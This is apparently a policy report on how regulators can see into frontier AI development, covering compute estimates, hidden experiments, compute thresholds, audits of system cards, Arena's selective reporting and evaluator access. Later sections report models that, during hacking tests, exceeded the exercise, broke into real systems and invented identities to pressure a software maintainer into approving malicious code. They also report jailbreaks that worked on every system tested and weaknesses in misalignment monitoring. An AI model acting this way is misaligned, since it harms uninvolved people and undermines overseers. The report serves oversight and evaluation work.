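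Power figures can be converted into chip counts. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and a guess at which generations OpenAI used. An estimate based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 is broadly similar, which is reassuring because the two estimates start from different evidence.

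But the starting point was a figure OpenAI had volunteered, and estimates for its competitors are less certain. The best power figure for Anthropic was 1.4 gigawatts, from an internal OpenAI memo about the company, and Epoch AI said only that Anthropic probably had over a million H100 equivalents. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI couldn't establish whether Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, used even half of that. The rest went to cloud customers and to products such as recommendation systems.

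The owner of a facility may not be the one using it, either. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100 equivalents. A satellite image would look the same before and after the deal. In September Epoch AI began a separate dataset on who uses AI chips rather than who owns them. It lists Anthropic and Google as customers of SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

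Cloud providers know who rented their chips, how many and for how long, which is more than anyone can learn from a satellite image. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that providers might notice a large unreported run, and they probably could if it came from a single customer at a single site. But Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI, so no one provider sees all its work, and two of the four compete with it. Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, so there is no independent provider to ask.

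Finding an unknown developer is even harder. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and one of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, depending on how long buyers take to install them. That range spans 4 million H100s, more than a hundred times the number needed for the larger run. The five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the total, which leaves many other places where a run could happen. A single building with 32,000 chips is still conspicuous, and somebody has to sell the chips and supply the electricity, but a run on 3,200 chips inside a large commercial data centre would not stand out.

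### Most of the compute goes to experiments

Even a regulator that knew about every released model would know about only a small part of the computing behind those models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share on final runs |
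|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The numbers are rough. OpenAI's total comes from newspaper reports about documents the company had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports also said OpenAI was spreading its research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. The Chinese companies' totals are firmer because both had to publish them when they listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%.

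Denain and Wu also warn that spending is an imperfect measure of operations. Researchers debug, restart failed jobs and leave chips idle between experiments, whereas engineers try to keep the hardware busy during a final run. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, but they would account for most operations only if the experiments were remarkably inefficient.

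The compute used for final training runs and the spending on R&D compute can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An official who watched only final runs would have thought OpenAI was slowing down.

Most of these experiments are probably harmless. Thousands will use tiny models to test a new way of filtering text. But the same budget also covers unreleased models, some of which may be as capable as any model on sale, and an outsider who sees only total spending can't tell how much went to each.

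### What counts towards 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's threshold of 10²⁶ both cover more than pretraining. The EU AI Act's recitals include compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and California's SB 53 adds the compute for the original training run to that for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

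Developers have some discretion in how they count training compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents frontier developers, recommends excluding recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation because storing the answer would take too much memory. It also recommends excluding discarded versions or branches of a model. Leaving these versions out makes sense if the purpose is to predict what the finished model can do, since they add nothing to its abilities. But a developer could then train ten trial versions with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, or 9 × 10²⁵ in total, without crossing the European threshold. Compute thresholds apply to the finished model, so they are a poor way to find hidden experiments.

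The best argument for thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, while a capability test needs a finished model. Thresholds also exempt universities and small firms without anyone having to judge what their models can do. Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for capability because more compute generally produces more capable models. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a September post in which Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

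A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time, though. Epoch AI found that as spending grows, more models cross any given threshold, so a regulator must either supervise more models or raise the threshold. But better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from smaller runs, which can fall below the threshold. Raising it would leave more of these efficient models unsupervised.

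### Anthropic's figures against the estimates

Outsiders can seldom check their estimates, because laboratories treat training compute as a trade secret. They got a partial check in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that some had taken far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

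Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so nobody can calculate the average error, but it could easily be large. Epoch AI had found that the compute used for frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, though it noted that it had little data on closed models after early 2025. Adding one year of that growth to the GPT-4.5 range would have given an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ operations for a frontier model. For a Claude model below 10²⁶, even the bottom of that range is about five times too high. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum post, also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

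Outsiders can misjudge a company's training runs if they infer them from its spending. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. That would be 1.4% of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI) puts at nearly $10 billion. Filings for share listings can show how such bills break down. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year went to serving customers. But a research bill of several billion dollars could cover one enormous run, dozens of medium-sized ones, or almost any number of experiments.

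If officials overestimate training compute and believe that every frontier model is well above 10²⁶, they will think a threshold at that level covers the frontier. It didn't cover most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. McCandlish said that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone had also failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, but this is hard to check because, as he added, Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

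The charts in Kaplan's article also disclosed three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a similar chart that included its own unreleased November model. In both cases, the public learned about the models because the company chose to publish a chart.

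### More capability from the same run

Both companies' charts plot pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on this number, and Kaplan's article is a reply. Kaplan objects that the loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

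| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations and guesses that o1's extra training took between 1% and 30% of that amount. On those figures, o1 took at most about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total. GPT-4.5 took more than 10²⁶, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered it but not o1, even though o1 scored higher.

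A law that counts reinforcement learning operations doesn't solve this, because they add much more capability than the same number used for pretraining. Progress also sped up as developers adopted reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

Pretraining a model to a given level of performance also takes less compute than it used to. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of the public data and model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a 44th of the compute for the same result. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would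 take 10²⁵ in less than four years. Each experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations and fairly easy tests, so the exact numbers may not hold for frontier models.

A model can often solve harder problems if its user pays for it to work longer, so some capability doesn't come from training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving when they do far more work per task than they ever did in training, and that this makes testing for dangerous abilities much harder. A regulator might approve a model based on a test with a $100 limit per task, and a customer could then spend $10,000 on a single task.

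Compute still matters, because a developer with ten times the compute will usually get a better model using the same methods. But officials don't know which methods a developer is using, so they can't infer much about how dangerous a run is from its size.

### Research done by AI agents

AI agents now design and run some of the experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's computing for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July. The two figures don't conflict, because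 they cover different periods and count different things, but lawmakers would have to choose which measure to use.

No American law in force makes developers report either number. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Without agreed definitions, the numbers reported under such a rule would not be comparable. For example, if an agent writes all the code for a researcher's idea, one company might count the agent as leading the work and another might count it as assisting.

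Automation will probably increase the number of experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which research progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If agents quadruple effective labour and compute stays the same, progress roughly doubles (4^0.55 ≈ 2.1). If the company also quadruples its compute, progress quadruples. Agents therefore give a company a strong reason to buy more chips and run more experiments on them. Tadepalli concludes that rules should restrict research compute. Outsiders can at least estimate the total.

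The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If staff can't read all the code, they are unlikely to read every experiment. A regulator could then miss a test that nobody chose to hide, because no employee had looked at the result.

AI agents leave better records than people do. An agent has to start each job through software that can record the instruction, code, data and result, whereas a researcher can try something and forget to write it down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, its owner, and links to the agent that started it and to any further jobs it started. An auditor could follow those links from a finished model back to the experiments behind it, including the failed ones. Each company would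 also publish a breakdown of its compute, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says don't advance capabilities.

The sample would be more likely to include large disguised projects than small ones, because projects would be selected in proportion to their compute. A disguised project that used 1% of the compute in that category would have about a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 30. If it ran for three months, it would have about an 84% chance of appearing in at least one of the six samples taken in that time. An evaluation that took ten seconds of a cluster's time would almost never be sampled, so a regulator looking for hidden tests would have to search the log itself.

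Dean and Larsen admit that a determined cheat could defeat their basic scheme. They think extra safeguards could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure. At the end of 2025, 6% of OpenAI's chips was about 100,000, as many as in the whole cluster in the earlier example, and that many chips could pass 10²⁶ operations in a month.

Automation should make experiments easier to follow for a regulator with the right to read such logs and software to search them, but it makes them harder to follow for a regulator without that right, because there are more experiments and the evidence visible from outside the company is no clearer. Two of the gaps that worry Dean and Larsen most are capability research filed under another name and computing done on chips outside the company's database. Outside estimates can help detect the use of those chips. If a company's cloud bills show 10% more chip-hours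 than its log, the log is missing some of the company's computing.

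## Audits of what developers disclose

To learn which tests a developer ran on a model and how the model performed, outsiders rely on what the developer writes, because cloud bills and satellite images don't show this. The main source is system cards, which describe a released model and its safety tests. Researchers have scored such documents against checklists since 2023. These scores cover only public information, and regulators may know more, so the scores are a rough minimum for what regulators can see.

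### One hundred items

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that make foundation models, which are large models with many uses, including frontier models and weaker ones. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items, with one point for each item a company had made public. Of these items, 34 concern the data, compute and other resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern what happens after release.

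Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed 89% of the time. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct mistakes or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it was willing to do for the index.

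The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all landed in the middle. The items that matter most for approval regulation show a clear pattern:

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who supplied its computing | 9 |
| Its thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
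| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 |
| Compute including experiments | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies publish capability results much more readily than risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could help somebody sue. The capability results are also hard to interpret because no company disclosed how many of the test questions might have been in its model's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

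OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute disclosure. In general, developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that probably took the most to train. IBM, which got full marks on compute, reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $2 million went to the final pretraining run. This fits Epoch AI's finding that final runs account for a minority of research spending, although Granite is far smaller than a frontier model.

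The item in the index that comes closest to covering hidden experiments is the one on compute use, including experiments. None of the 100 items covers how often a developer ran a test or which results it left out. A company could score 100 even if it ran every safety test ten times and published only the best result from each.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41, partly because the questions changed. Only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed, and the additions included xAI, which scored low. Better evidence that companies became less open is that AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and that the number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to seven.

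These scores describe models from the spring of 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce its rules, so they mostly show what companies disclose voluntarily. Rankings also depend heavily on what the researchers choose to score. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and that Anthropic led in five of the index's six domains.

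### What a system card leaves open

A company can earn the point for publishing risk results even if nobody outside can interpret them. Suppose a system card reports that a model correctly answered 20% of a set of difficult questions about dangerous biology. If the model had one attempt at each question and a 20% chance of getting any of them right, then over ten attempts it would get each question right at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone able to recognise a correct answer could keep asking until the model gave one. If the developer's threshold for concern is 50%, the model is well below it with one attempt per question and well above it with ten. A reader therefore needs the number of attempts and the threshold as well as the score.

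*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its three lead authors based their list of criteria on shortcomings they had noticed in recent system cards, then revised it with comments from 23 outside experts, some of them from AI companies. A system card gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 to find places where more detail would noticeably help readers. The developers wrote these reports before the standard existed, so low marks would not mean that they had ignored it.

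*STREAM* helps readers judge the tests that a report includes, but it is less help with unfavourable results that the report omits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of information that developers could give outside evaluators. The most complete level includes full internal reports with methods, thresholds and results, plus red-teaming transcripts. Even at the minimal level, developers would tell evaluators about conflicting results from their internal runs, which are among the results they have most reason to leave out of a public document.

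Some system cards contain bad news. As Martino Lena points out, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard, and said that it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A company that used its system cards only as advertising would be unlikely to publish this. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI had worse findings that it left out.

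### No second file to compare

Erick Turner's team found the unpublished antidepressant trials by comparing journal articles with the FDA's files. Auditors of system cards have only the list of tests that the developer published. They can tell when a card gives no threshold for a test, because they know a test should have one, but they can't tell when the developer ran a test and left it out of the card.

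*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published evaluation results into a common format. The system lacks results that nobody published or contributed. According to the paper, these probably differ systematically from the results it has, though it can't estimate how. The system doesn't assign letter grades or pass marks, because readers might mistake thorough documentation of a test for proof that the test was good.

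*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) mapped which kinds of safety evidence are public for several AI systems. Its comparison relied on estimates for 13 of 70 entries. The paper warns against treating gaps in documentation as evidence of what a developer intended or how much it invested in safety. That caution applies to all of these audits, because a company may test carefully but score low by publishing little, or score high by publishing everything about a few easy tests.

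Demanding the developer's own records would give officials a second list, but no audit of documents can count an experiment that nobody wrote down.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

Part of this voluntary practice became a legal duty in California in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer that already puts the required risk results in its system card complies without writing anything new. The law requires developers to publish some report when they release a model, which the index found only four of 13 companies doing, but it largely lets them decide how detailed the report is.

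Anthropic has published the risk framework that the law also requires. The framework covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to DLA Piper (2025), a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The law doesn't define a material modification, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change needs an explanation.

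Anyone who saved an old version of a published framework can compare it with the new one to find changes. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines changes that frontier developers make to their safety frameworks without disclosing them. Outsiders cannot check a test log this way if only the developer has seen it.

Published frameworks also let outsiders accuse a company of breaking its own rules. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk level and OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording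 was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

This case supports disclosure, since a small group working from public documents raised a serious question within weeks of the law taking effect. It also shows how much a developer controls when it writes the rule, judges whether its model complies, and publishes its interpretation on release day. An approval regulator would have settled the rule's meaning before the release.

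### Twenty-seven private entries

The best evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Developers care about these scores because customers, investors and journalists read them.

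*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, compare their scores, and put only their favourite on the public ranking. To identify these companies, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They counted ten private variants from Google, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate ranking for models that can read images, which brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

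Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same ranking. This doesn't affect the count of variants, but it is a reason for caution about their estimate of how much Meta gained.

That estimate is the weakest part of the paper. The researchers simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the number of entries grew. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points with ten variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 in another. These can't both be right for the same family, since more entries should raise the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers simply chose how much the simulated scores varied, and that this choice determines the result. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the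 gain disappears as new users vote.

Singh and colleagues also tested this in practice by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can pick its best score benefits from noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

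A rough calculation suggests that luck alone raises the top score by less than the simulation implies. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of ten identical entries would then score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. A gain of 100 points from ten entries would need a standard deviation of about 65, so the variants would have to differ in quality. In that case the developer would mostly be choosing a better model, which LMArena considers a useful service.

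LMArena denies that it favoured large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, every developer may enter as many variants as the system can handle, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues wanted the operator to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time, but it did neither. The 30 April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers test several variants and get the results privately. If a developer later releases one of those variants publicly, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

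New votes remove most of the luck from the winner's score, but the other scores remain unpublished. The programmer Simon Willison thought the operator's first response missed this point, because the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company builds models in general. They would also give a regulator a record of the failed trials.

Arena is also an easy case to audit. Its operator has a complete record of the entries and could give it to officials who asked. The researchers could count variants only because the models were answering the public, and even then they needed months of data. Internal evaluations have no outside host and no public users, so nobody could use the same method on them.

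### The tested model and the released one

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download. When Arena's operator added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

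Meta said that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the label was accurate. But readers were not told that the score belonged to a different model from the one Meta released. Arena's operator said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer". For models it lists before their public launch, Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical.

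OpenAI was more open about a similar change to o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3 had solved 75.7% of a set of reasoning puzzles, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The o3 that went on sale the following April scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, according to The Decoder. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public model was not the one ARC Prize had tested, and ARC Prize added a notice to its original post. Differences in computing power between the settings may explain part of the gap.

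In both cases the tested model did better than the one released to the public. If these had been tests for dangerous abilities, the regulator would have overestimated the danger of the released model. The greater risk is that a developer tests an early version and then releases a more capable one. With tests of behaviour, a good result for one version is weak evidence about another, whether that version is more capable or less, because tuning a model for conversation can change which requests it refuses.

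### Reasons for withholding results

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Wan and colleagues mention that copyright lawsuits make it risky for a company to describe its training data, and that a company may hope to gain an advantage from its computing. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

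Because competitors can read anything a developer publishes, trade secrets are a good reason to withhold information from the public, but not from a regulator that must keep it confidential. Drug companies give the FDA manufacturing data that they would never publish.

Officials can also read most material on biological and cyber hazards that shouldn't be made public, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. They can read test questions too, which can end up in the training data of future models if published. Developers also sometimes overstate how much they need to keep secret. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both publish enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point for that disclosure.

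Giving this material to officials carries risks. An agency that held every developer's most dangerous transcripts would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff might later take jobs with competitors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests redacting sensitive details that aren't essential to a result, or restricting who can see the riskiest reports. Officials could also read some files only on the developer's premises. The risks are reasons to control how a regulator sees the evidence, but they don't justify withholding it altogether.

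Only national security could justify a developer withholding information from a particular regulator. If an American agency classifies its measurements of a model's hacking abilities, the developer may have no right to show them to a Californian official who lacks clearance or to the AI Office in Brussels. Some regulator should still see the measurements, but it may not be the one that has to decide.

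Fear of lawsuits is different because it explains why developers withhold information but doesn't justify it. It also discourages disclosure to regulators, since documents a company gives them can later end up in court. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep fewer records.

None of these grounds for redaction covers the number of times a developer ran a test. A statement that a model failed nine times out of ten contains no instructions and almost nothing that a competitor could use. SB 53 requires developers to describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so readers at least learn that something is missing. They don't learn about a test that the developer never mentioned, because leaving it out requires no redaction.

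## Reviews by evaluators with inside access

Auditors of system cards can see only what the developer published. A few outside evaluators have also had internal material to compare it with. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has read internal versions of several Anthropic risk reports, and in 2026 some of its staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have also tested models with developers' help. The findings of these evaluators are the best evidence so far of what a regulator would learn from closer access, though most of the detail concerns one company that gave access voluntarily.

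### What each kind of access can answer

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the early case for giving evaluators deeper access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine and change the model's weights (its parameters). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. It argues that black-box tests alone can't support a rigorous audit, because they miss failures that someone able to look inside the model could find.

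In practice there are more grades of access than that:

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What the evaluator still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Whether the model shows an ability or behaviour when asked | Abilities that safeguards block |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards | How the safeguards hold up in the released product |
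| The model's full reasoning text | Whether the model noticed the test, or planned something it left out of its answer | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| The weights | Whether a little more training brings out hidden abilities | Other versions that the developer trained |
| Training records and internal logs | Which versions exist, how the developer trained them, how often it tested them | Whatever the developer didn't record |
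| Interviews with staff | Why a team made its choices, and which records to ask for | Whatever staff don't know or won't discuss |

The top four rows all concern a single model. An evaluator with the weights and unlimited time could learn a great deal about that model without finding out that the developer had trained nine others or run the same safety test ten times. Only records and staff can reveal a hidden experiment, so the deepest technical access is not necessarily the most useful to an approval regulator.

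Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains examples of facts that only records would reveal. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, the topics in Anthropic's report include a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developer didn't want) and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Nobody could have learned about the unmonitored agents by questioning a finished model.

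### Tests of one model

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it through the ordinary programming interface. METR gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what it could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer. A regulator with the same access would have known that Mythos 5 was at least as capable as its test scores indicated, but would have had to ask Anthropic how much more capable it might be.

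Government testers have reported similar limits. In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (now CAISI and the AI Security Institute) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, worked in most cases. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. They gave Anthropic the results before the release and published them about four weeks after it.

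The British institute had tested more than 30 models by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It reported finding jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system it tested, though they had become harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Officials can measure how hard a model is to jailbreak well with queries alone, because they are testing the same product an attacker would use.

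The institute also tested Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately allowed internet access, as was their standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and has stopped allowing internet access by default.

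So officials can discover alarming behaviour that a test of the safeguarded product might have missed, but they can also cause an incident while looking for it. Forty-three runs are enough to find behaviour that occurs in a fifth of them, but if a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, there is only about a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs. The developer may have millions of runs on file, so it is much more likely to have a record of the behaviour, whether or not anyone has looked.

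In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, but it missed a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff assembling transcripts for METR the next month noticed a set the search had overlooked, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

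The company found the fourth incident after METR's request led it to re-examine its files, much as the EPA's amnesty led chemical companies to search theirs. An outside reviewer can therefore help both the developer and the regulator learn more, even if the reviewer reads only a tiny part of the material.

### The review of October 2026

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report allows a fairly direct comparison of what the public and an evaluator saw. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR the internal one. One part of the report covers the risk that a misaligned model causes catastrophic harm, mainly while working inside the company.

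Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities or to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent harm if a model did attempt something catastrophic. The analysis centres on Mythos 5 and a model identified only as Model 2, which readers can't test.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the misalignment risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the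 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

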